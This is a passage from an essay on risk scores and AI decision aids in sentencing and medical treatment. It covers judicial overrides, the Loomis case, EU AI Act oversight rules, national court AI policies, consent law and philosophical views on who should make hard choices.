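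Counting overrides takes less work. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advise that county to clarify its procedures for overrides and monitor how they affect decisions. The total alone is not very informative, as the Dane County figures show, so an approver should also check whether overrides are harsher or more lenient than the advice and which groups receive them. Stevenson and Doleac found the leniency towards young defendants and the unequal treatment of Black defendants this way.

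Many overrides don't prove that oversight works, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges who set bail, some of whom did better than the algorithm by overriding it. The judges who did better were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse often jailed defendants because of an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct.

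The form for recording an override should distinguish two reasons. A judge may think that the score overestimates this burglar's risk, or may accept the score but think that his treatment matters more. If a court's judges never give the second reason in a year of sentencing with a risk score, the approver should ask whether they still consider the other purposes of sentencing. Judges should also have to give a reason when they follow the score, because otherwise agreeing with it saves them work. Written reasons can still leave out what influenced a decision, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with judges showed, and Green and Chen's participants didn't realise that the score had changed how they decided.

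Recording a view before seeing the score makes the score's influence easier to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. Testing whether recording a view first also protects people from undue influence would require comparing them with people who saw the advice immediately, and none of the court studies above included that comparison. In the larynx case, the first view recorded should be the patient's. Her doctor can ask what she cares about and write it down before opening the tool.

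The last check is to show what the score leaves out. A line beside the burglar's score could state that it doesn't measure what he deserves or how well he might respond to treatment. None of the court studies above tested such a line, but Green and Chen's experiment gives some reason for caution. Their participants read an introduction that explained the considerations other than risk, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The score still seemed to change how they weighed risk. A reminder beside every score might work better than a single lesson at the start, and a court could test the reminder by showing it to a random half of its judges.

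An approver should repeat these checks, because people's use of an aid changes. Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk scores less over the years. Doctors could come to rely on a tool more if it is right for months and they stop looking for its mistakes.

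## What the law reserves for a human decision-maker

Most legal rules on decision aids concern who decides, or whether the aid is accurate and unbiased. Few concern how the decision-maker balances one value against another, and the main exception is the law of consent to medical treatment. A court that never tests how a score affects its judges therefore probably breaks no law.

### The Loomis case

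Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales, and a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to two consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

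Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. The company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check its accuracy. The score also described groups of offenders rather than him, and it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the facts about his record that went into the score, that a judge who considers the score alongside other evidence still passes an individual sentence, and that including sex makes the predictions more accurate.

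The court allowed judges to use a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, or set the conditions of supervision. But a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

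It is hard to let judges use risk scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison while forbidding them to use the scores to decide who goes there, because diverting some offenders by score also determines which ones are imprisoned. Suppose two burglars differ only in their COMPAS scores, and both would have gone to prison before COMPAS existed. The judge diverts the one with the low score. The other gets the sentence he would have got anyway, so his score hasn't made his punishment harsher, but the difference in scores is the only reason he is in prison and the first man isn't.

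Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry five cautions:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs the factors.
- The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The tool's makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

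The first four are about accuracy, bias or the means of checking them, and only the last is about what the tool is for. The judges recognized that the aims of a sentence, which they listed as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, conflict with one another. They called a risk tool a "poor fit" for deciding a sentence's length and severity, but didn't say how much weight to give risk relative to what the offender deserves.

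Two of the judges wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, in the sense of depending on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the lawyers had been unable to explain how COMPAS worked and that her colleagues had refused a brief from the company that made it. Her proposal would give an appeal court more to examine, but mostly about the tool rather than how the judge balanced the purposes of the sentence.

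The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. A year later, in *State v. Gordon*, Iowa's Supreme Court left a similar due process question undecided because the defendant hadn't raised it at sentencing. Canada's Supreme Court ruled against the prison service in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), but on grounds of accuracy, because the service hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its risk tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

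### Why Loomis doesn't catch a hard choice

The trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He may have been right, but a judge's word is weak evidence, because the participants in Green and Chen's experiment didn't seem to notice that a score had changed how they decided.

Hard choices create a further difficulty, because good independent reasons support both options. The judge in the burglar's case can justify prison by citing the householder's loss and the burglar's record, or the community order by citing his addiction and the treatment on offer. If she leans towards the order, sees a score of 8 out of 10 and switches to prison, she can still write a truthful explanation that cites the loss and the record and adds that the score reinforced her view. Her sentence passes the Loomis test even though the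 score changed the outcome.

The test works better in one-sided cases. If a high score led a judge to imprison a first offender for stealing a chocolate bar, no other factor would support the sentence, and an appeal court could see that.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. According to Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

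The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Even with all of this in place, the judge in the burglar's case could give risk more weight after seeing the score than she did before. Article 14 has no rule about how she balances risk against what the burglar deserves. Its strictest requirement, that two qualified people separately confirm a result, applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, and whether two faces match is a question of fact.

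The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies examples of court software largely by how much each system influences the decision. Software is high-risk if it drafts the reasons for a judgment, or if it finds similar past cases and suggests text for the new decision. A program may be exempt if it only sorts the facts of repetitive claims, or if it checks a judge's finished draft and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address, without suggesting answers. A court could use this kind of checking program to remind a judge that her draft doesn't mention the burglar's treatment report. She would already have formed her own view, and the court would have fewer legal duties than if the software proposed a twelve-month sentence.

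None of the Commission's examples is a reoffending risk score. Such a score would probably count as high-risk when a court uses it to assess an offender, and the exemptions wouldn't apply because it profiles a person. But the Act doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it excludes a form whose points a clerk adds up by hand, even if judges follow the form more closely than they would follow any software.

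The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them, through an amending regulation known as the Omnibus, to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used by courts and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, and so probably the firm's larynx tool. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A court that starts using a risk tool in November 2027 might therefore have more than two and a half years before it must comply.

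### Courts that restrict their own judges

Some courts have issued stricter rules for themselves. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, banned the district judges under it from using AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", according to Hindustan Times' *Kerala HC issues norms for use of AI by judges*. The ban covers all AI tools, not only chatbots, and NDTV's *Kerala High Court bans AI tools for decision making* reports that anyone who breaks it may face disciplinary action.

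Gujarat's High Court followed in April 2026 with a policy that expressly bars AI from bail and sentencing, as The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy* reports. AI may not write a judgment there "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", according to the policy as quoted in Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. The court reasons that weighing evidence and exercising discretion belong "exclusively to the domain of the human mind", according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. A ban this wide would also rule out the Malaysian sentencing system and any consistency it brought.

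Quebec courts' guidelines forbid any use of generative AI that has "the effect or purpose of determining the legal outcome", according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. A judge who adopts a chatbot's proposed sentence would break this rule, however carefully she reviewed it. The guidelines don't restrict conventional risk scores, because these are not generative AI.

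Senior judges in England and Wales published a position statement on AI in October 2026. It bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's discretion, and requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every output, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). The statement sits alongside guidance for judges last updated in October 2025 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI*, 2026).

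Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said at the time that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That is a sensible way to check a summary of the law, but it wouldn't protect a burglar when the judge faces a hard choice between two sentences. Both sentences are acceptable, so a judge who checks only for acceptability would approve whichever one the software proposed.

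Other courts have chosen looser wording. According to iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*, judges in Morocco should not treat AI as an "absolute basis" for a decision, which seems to let them use it as a partial one. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may not decide in a judge's place and that its output is for reference only.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

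Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and people who explicitly consent. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal justice. If "solely" meant that no human took any part, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee press a button to approve each decision.

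In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case was brought by a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. She challenged her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that the lender had made the decision. In the same year, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had removed some drivers automatically, because the company hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

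These rulings depend on how people use an output rather than on who formally makes the decision. But influence is hard to prove. In the SCHUFA case, a low score almost always led to refusal, but the Dane County trial showed that agreement with a tool can be weak evidence of its influence. A person who wins under Article 22 may have the case reconsidered by a human, who is as free as before to decide how to weigh the values.

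### Consent to treatment

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she didn't consider in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

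In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about the material risks of a treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that a risk's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is material, because that also depends on what the patient cares about.

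So doctors must tell the woman with the larynx tumour that surgery would take away her natural speech, even if the hospital's tool ranks surgery first. She may refuse the operation for reasons that the tool gives no weight to. If she were in England and unconscious, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 would still require the people deciding for her to consider her past wishes, beliefs and values as far as they could find them out.

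Her right to choose covers only the treatments on offer. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors judge which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support their judgment. If her doctor concluded from the tool's ranking that radiotherapy wasn't a reasonable option, and a responsible body of medical opinion agreed, he could lawfully not mention it, however much she valued her voice.

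### Insurers and denials of care

Some US states also require a person to decide whether a health insurer can deny care as medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

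These laws restrict only refusals, so an insurer can still use a machine to approve care. They resemble sentencing law more than consent law because they specify who must decide. If the woman's insurer questions whether she needs radiotherapy, a clinician has to decide whether the treatment is medically necessary, not how much she wants to keep her voice.

| Rule | Who must decide | Whose values count |
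|---|---|---|
| Consent to treatment (*Montgomery*) | The patient | Hers |
| Denials of care (SB 1120) | A qualified clinician | Not stated, beyond medical necessity |
| Sentencing with a score (*Loomis*) | The judge | The purposes of sentencing, in any balance the judge can explain |
| Oversight under the AI Act | Someone able to override the system | Not stated |

Sentencing law can't simply copy consent law, because a sentence affects people other than the offender. A legislature could give more guidance on how to balance the competing values, for instance through a presumption in favour of treatment, but a rule that a human must decide doesn't provide that guidance.

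### When a signature is enough

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off refusals of payment in batches after a computer flagged the claims. Over two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay doctors faster. A licensed doctor had signed every refusal, so the refusals would have formally met a law that required only a doctor's decision. Arizona tries to prevent this by requiring a personal review.

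A judge can study the burglar's file for an hour and still choose prison because of the score. If she explains the sentence in full, she has complied with *Loomis* and with the English requirement to review and approve each output. The woman's doctor can likewise describe every material risk, show her a screen with surgery in green and get her signature on a consent form.

Quebec's rule and the SCHUFA ruling could cover some of these cases, because both depend on how much an aid actually influences a decision. But neither Quebec's guidelines nor Article 22 requires a court or hospital to measure that influence.

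## Which choices should stay with people, and with which people

Legislators can require a signature from a doctor or a judge without explaining why a person should decide. Philosophers have offered several explanations, some of which apply only to hard choices and others to easy ones as well. An explanation of why a patient should choose her own treatment may not apply to a judge sentencing a defendant.

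### Leaving it to a rule or a coin

On one view, hard choices give nobody a special claim to decide. If neither option is better, the woman with the larynx tumour can't complain that surgery was the worse treatment, and the burglar can't complain that prison was the wrong sentence. A published rule or a random draw could therefore settle either choice without error, and would save people time and worry.

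Laitinen and Sahlgren end their paper on robots with a suggestion of this kind. A robot that faced a hard choice, perhaps between two delivery routes, could treat both options as good enough, flip a coin and carry on. They say only that the idea deserves a closer look.

When a machine chooses, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the result. Many writers worry about these "responsibility gaps", but Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic because whatever people do, they give up something that matters. A man who has to choose a treatment for his unconscious wife may blame himself for years whichever one he picks, but he might not if a machine made the choice.

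A doctor can wrong a patient without giving her a worse treatment. Suppose a woman has two possible treatments, neither better than the other, and one is to remove her larynx. While she is under anaesthetic for a biopsy, her surgeon tosses a coin, and he removes her larynx because it lands heads. He wrongs her because he had no right to choose between the treatments.

Defenders of the coin can reply that he would have wronged her just as much if surgery had clearly been better. Her authority over her own body covers easy choices too, so the example doesn't show that hard choices are special. She could even toss a coin herself. This reply works, but it narrows their view to the claim that a rule or a coin may settle a hard choice only if someone entitled to make that choice has agreed to use it.

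Even then, a coin toss seems to suit some hard choices better than others. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona for his holiday. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student might find neither option better even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be. Tossing a coin seems wrong here, and anyone who thinks it would do no harm has to explain why it seems so wrong.

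### Commitment

Chang's explanation is that a person can create new reasons when she makes a hard choice. In *Hard Choices*, she calls these will-based reasons, and a person creates them by putting her will behind some feature of an option. Given reasons come from facts outside her will, such as each treatment's survival rate. If the woman's given reasons are on a par, she can commit herself to keeping her natural speech. This gives her a new reason to choose radiotherapy, which may make it the treatment she has most reason to choose. A coin toss could also select radiotherapy, but it wouldn't change her reasons.

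Chang argues for this power in three steps:

1. Committing to something is different from believing in it, wanting it or planning it. It involves willing something to be a reason.
2. A person who does this presupposes that she can succeed, as someone who stipulates the meaning of a word presupposes that she can give it that meaning.
3. It is implausible that some principle independent of the will would hand people a reason whenever they engaged in this activity.

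Chang concludes that if commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating new ones. But the second step doesn't show that commitments do create reasons, because someone who casts a spell also presupposes that it can work. Chang also argues from freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean discovering and obeying them. She thinks people are freer than that, though given reasons still set limits, so nobody can will herself a reason to commit murder.

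Chang accepts machines that choose for us, provided they stop when the options are on a par. Some technologists want to ban machines from ever choosing in a person's place, but she thinks no government could enforce such a ban worldwide, and she points out that banks' algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage. Her objection to tossing a coin when options are on a par rests only on how the options compare, so it seems to leave room for tossing one for other reasons, such as saving time in an emergency.

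Chang's own concession about drifting raises the most serious difficulty. People who drift choose an option intentionally but without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please their parents. In Chang's example, which Cheng records, someone drifts into a relationship with Harry. Committing to him would have made him the best partner for her, but because she drifts, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that drifting is as rational as committing, because neither goes against the given reasons. If so, it is hard to see what is irrational about following a coin toss or choosing whichever treatment the hospital's screen shows first.

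Chang can reply that someone who drifts passes up a chance to commit, while an aid that settles the choice takes that chance away. In her interview with Cherwell, she said that machines can't commit for us, however sophisticated they are. This is a good reply, but it supports only keeping the chance open. It also shows a weakness in her proposed design, in which the machine halts and waits for a person, who may then drift towards the option at the top of the screen. That is another reason to ask the woman what she cares about before showing her any ranking.

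Laitinen and Sahlgren object that people use similar powers outside hard choices. A person can promise to do what she already had good reason to do, a meeting can vote on something obvious, and a patient may refuse a treatment that is clearly better for her. Chang could answer that refusing a better treatment doesn't make the worse one the right choice, and that only in a hard choice can a commitment change which option the patient has most reason to take. That answer seems right. If so, commitment explains why a hard choice matters so much to the person who makes it, but her right to decide must have another basis, because she has that right in easy choices too.

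### Writing one's own life

The philosopher Atay Kozlovski builds on Chang's view to say what people lose when machines choose for them. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023), he first rejects two common tests for which decisions people should keep: how much is at stake and whether the decision is personal. He points out that people already let software trade stocks and drive cars, and thinks they can properly delegate some high-stakes decisions. He also says that if there were a correct answer about which job was ideal for someone, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision was personal.

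Kozlovski thinks that whether a choice should stay with people depends on its structure. His example is someone making a hard choice between life as a musician and a secure job in accountancy. Ordinary decisions have a right answer to find, but this one doesn't, and by choosing, the person decides whether to be someone who puts art or security first. An algorithm could easily pick one of the jobs, but the person would then give up the power to shape who they are. Kozlovski also says that people facing a hard choice need to commit, whereas Chang allows them to drift.

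Chang's account is a problem for Kozlovski here, because she thinks options can be on a par in choices about hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens. A man who lets a website pick his toaster oven loses very little of his authorship. Kozlovski could reply that the structure of a choice determines whether it leaves any room for authorship, while the stakes determine how much of a life depends on it. This reply is plausible and would count the woman's treatment among the choices that matter most, but it relies partly on the stakes, which he had rejected as a test on their own.

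If the woman can't bear to choose and asks her doctor to decide, she has still made a decision about how to live with her illness. Danaher's point about the burden of tragic choices is a reason to respect that decision.

Kozlovski extends the idea from individuals to groups. A company can decide whether it stands for teamwork or individual efficiency, and a society can decide whether to put the worst off first. But people who lose a vote must live with a decision they opposed, and it would be odd to tell them they made it. Whether they can reasonably accept it depends on how the group decided and on what grounds, which is why Herlitz pairs criteria with a fair procedure.

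### Someone who can answer for the decision

Other philosophers would keep some decisions with people even where a machine could find the right answer. Tasioulas (2022) argues for this in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, and also makes an argument, similar to Kozlovski's, that applies only when there is no single best option. For example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there may be no single best profession for her. Leaving such choices to people lets them express and develop their tastes and characters.

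Tasioulas recognises that this is less straightforward for public decisions. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements, such as two judges giving different sentences for the same crime. Tasioulas complains that they treat bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Judges also have to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused person's dependants. Some of the variation may therefore come from judges choosing differently among acceptable options.

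But that variation affects who goes to prison, and a sentence isn't meant to develop the judge's character. Tasioulas says that judges' autonomy has to be balanced against treating like cases alike, and that neither solution may be better overall. So how much discretion judges should have may itself be a hard choice.

Tasioulas's argument about accountability doesn't depend on hard choices. He contrasts diagnosing cancer with sentencing an offender. For a diagnosis, accuracy may matter so much that patients hardly care whether a doctor or a machine produced it. But even if a robot judge were less biased than a human one, it couldn't answer for its decisions as a human judge can, and the defendant might not get reasons he could understand. Tasioulas also thinks a robot judge would damage the reciprocity among fellow citizens that he considers central to the rule of law.

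Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, explain what that reciprocity could mean. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be liable to have such decisions made about them. The legal system will therefore not be ready for robot judges, they say, until it has robot defendants. They prefer this defence of human judgement because it doesn't depend on results, whereas the common defence, that people catch errors machines miss, will weaken as machines improve. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone today knows that they could be a defendant next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries first arose.

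They are arguing against a trend among legal scholars, many of whom have come to treat automation and standardisation as an ideal, according to a review of their article published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

The best objection comes from *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023), which argues that role-reversibility serves further ends that AI judges might achieve without it. For example, a judge who could never be a defendant might be careless about how harsh prison is, or might favour people of her own class. If role-reversibility matters because it restrains judges like her, a machine with no class to favour may not need the same restraint. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that human judges must be open to judgement themselves. In practice, though, this may not restrain them much, since few judges expect ever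 to be addicted to drugs and sentenced for burglary.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reply that being able to stand in the defendant's place makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A programmer could make software take a month off the sentence of any defendant who shows remorse, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could fairly call this a more lenient rule rather than mercy. If they are right, mercy is a reason to have human judges for all sentencing, because judges can also show mercy in easy cases, to people who clearly deserve prison, but it doesn't explain why the judge in the burglar's case should be free to choose the harsher of two sentences.

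Accountability seems a firmer basis, though it also faces an objection. Thomsen wants the people who program a sentencing system to publish the program, and a minister who adopted it could answer for it in parliament. That would make someone accountable for the policy, but nobody could tell the burglar that they had read his file, listened to his lawyer and decided that the policy should apply to him.

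### Three ways for a machine to respond

Wang asks what a machine should do once it has identified a hard choice. It could refer the choice to a person, pick at random, or resolve the choice itself. In his strict sense of the word, someone resolves a hard choice by deliberating until she has a preference where she had none, without learning any new facts. If Sartre's student reflects and decides to fight, he has changed his priorities and, to some extent, remade himself. Tossing a coin would not resolve the choice, because he would pick an option without forming a preference.

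Wang calls the machine's difficulty the resolution problem. He knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its own ends as people do. Some systems can adjust the rewards they pursue, but people design the adjustment procedure for their own purposes. Circumstances shape people too, but people don't usually revise their aims to serve someone else's design. Wang presents this as a limit of current systems and doesn't claim it is permanent.

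He thinks the best response depends on the setting:

- Referring every hard choice to a person would be dangerous in a self-driving car, and probably in some uses in trading, medicine and war.
- Picking at random is faster and cheaper, and may be fairer. But it breaks the causal link between what the chooser has in mind and what happens, so it partly releases the chooser from accountability.
- Resolution by the machine becomes worth considering where neither of these is suitable. A machine that could change its own objectives might adopt some that people don't share, and its decisions would be even harder to explain.

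Wang also warns against a double standard. Ordinary computer programs have made choices for people for decades, and nobody required them to recognise hard ones. He thinks the problem is more pressing with AI because people use it more generally and supervise it less closely.

The time available for a decision affects whether it is practical to consult someone, but not whom to consult. The woman with the tumour would be entitled to choose her treatment whether her doctors had ten weeks or ten minutes. Wang leaves this question open. He accepts that people may need to make some trade-offs themselves, whatever machines can do, but he lists gains and risks because he thinks a verdict would be premature.

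Having a machine resolve the choice wouldn't help her, for a simpler reason. Even if a future system could reflect on survival and speech and come to prefer radiotherapy, she would still have no preference herself. She could take its view as advice, as she might take a friend's.

### From the patient to the judge

The same problem arises when one person chooses for another. The woman who commits herself to keeping her voice gives herself a reason for her choice, and she will live with the result. A judge who commits herself to rehabilitation also gives herself a reason, but her commitment doesn't give the burglar or the householder any reason to accept her decision.

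Commitment is a poor model for sentencing because of several features that make it attractive in private life. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that a promise depends on someone else's acceptance, whereas a person can make a commitment alone, without anyone else having to recognise it. A person can also undo a commitment a moment later, as people do when they have second thoughts before a wedding. The woman may change her mind as often as she likes before treatment starts. But if a judge committed herself to punishment on Monday and recovery on Tuesday, she would send one burglar to prison and the next to treatment for no reason that either could accept.

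Chang also thinks that our commitments make each of us a distinctive person. If one patient commits herself to her voice and another to living as long as possible, they get different treatments and neither has a complaint. If two judges commit themselves differently, they give different sentences to burglars whose cases match, and the burglar sent to prison does have a complaint. Authorship therefore supports the patient's authority to decide, but not that of a judge or of a doctor who chooses for a patient.

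A judge's authority must come from something else, most obviously her office. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that only the person chairing a meeting has the power to run it, however capable the others are. That power comes with the position and passes to the next chair. Similarly, a burglar can accept a sentence from a judge whose personal values he rejects, because the law gave her the job. But a legislature could also give the job to software, so office alone doesn't show that a judge has to be human.

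Accountability and role-reversibility (the judge could also be judged) are reasons to have a human judge, while equal treatment is a reason to have a common rule, which software might apply more reliably than people. A public body can combine a common rule with human judgment by setting a presumption and leaving judges to identify the exceptions.

The public body's decision will be more like a promise than like one of Chang's commitments. It has to be public, people have to be able to rely on it, and officials can't drop it overnight just because they feel differently. Kozlovski's claim that a society can commit itself to helping the worst off first probably requires this kind of commitment.

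### Four cases

Most of these writers don't discuss all four of the cases below, so the table applies their arguments to them.

| View | Competent patient | Unconscious patient | Transplant list | Burglar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is reserved | The patient, or any method she agrees to | Whoever has authority, or a draw they agree to | A published rule or a lottery | A published rule, which software may apply |
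| People must commit | The patient | Nobody can commit for her | People who commit to a rule | The judge |
| People must be authors | The patient | Nobody can fully replace her | Society | Society, through its laws |
| Someone must answer for it | The patient | A person who can explain the choice | Officials who answer to the public | A human judge |
| It depends on the setting | The patient, because there is time | A relative if there is time, otherwise a set procedure | Officials choose the rule and a machine applies it | A judge, because there is time |
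| **Where they agree** | She has the authority | Her known wishes come first | A machine may apply a rule that people chose | The law limits which sentences are open |

The views disagree about the competent patient only if she wants to toss a coin or leave the choice to a machine. Chang would say that the way the two treatments compare does not justify tossing a coin. That is a criticism of how she chooses, and it does not entitle anyone else to choose for her. Her doctor should offer her more time and help, and should respect her decision if she still wants to toss a coin.

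Suppose instead that the patient is unconscious and her sister has to decide. If the sister knows that the patient would never have accepted life without a larynx, the choice isn't hard and she should refuse surgery. If what she knows doesn't rule out either treatment, a preference predictor can estimate how likely the patient would be to choose each one, but it can't make a commitment for her. The sister can't either, because if she commits herself to the patient's voice, she gives a reason only to herself. She is still the right person to choose, since she knows the patient and can explain the decision to her afterwards. If she finds the choice unbearable, she may ask the doctors to make it or to draw lots between the two treatments. Danaher's argument is most persuasive here, provided that the sister asks for this relief and the hospital doesn't impose it.

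The views differ on how to set the weights in the transplant ranking. People who think no choices need to be reserved for people would accept a lottery between defensible sets of weights, while the others want people to choose, which a board has time to do. Role-reversibility fits this case surprisingly well because any board member could one day need new lungs. That gives members some reason to choose weights they could accept as patients, though it doesn't settle which of several acceptable sets to adopt.

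The views differ most on the burglar's case. Thomsen would in principle let software pass the sentence, although Ryberg doubts that anyone could yet show that it performed better than a judge. Chang's argument supports leaving the choice to the judge, but it doesn't justify letting her settle the burglar's future by deciding what kind of person she wants to be. If the legislature has set a presumption for such cases, she should follow it when she finds neither sentence better and no reason to make an exception. If there is no presumption, she has to choose for herself, and she should give a reason she would be willing to apply to the next burglar like him.
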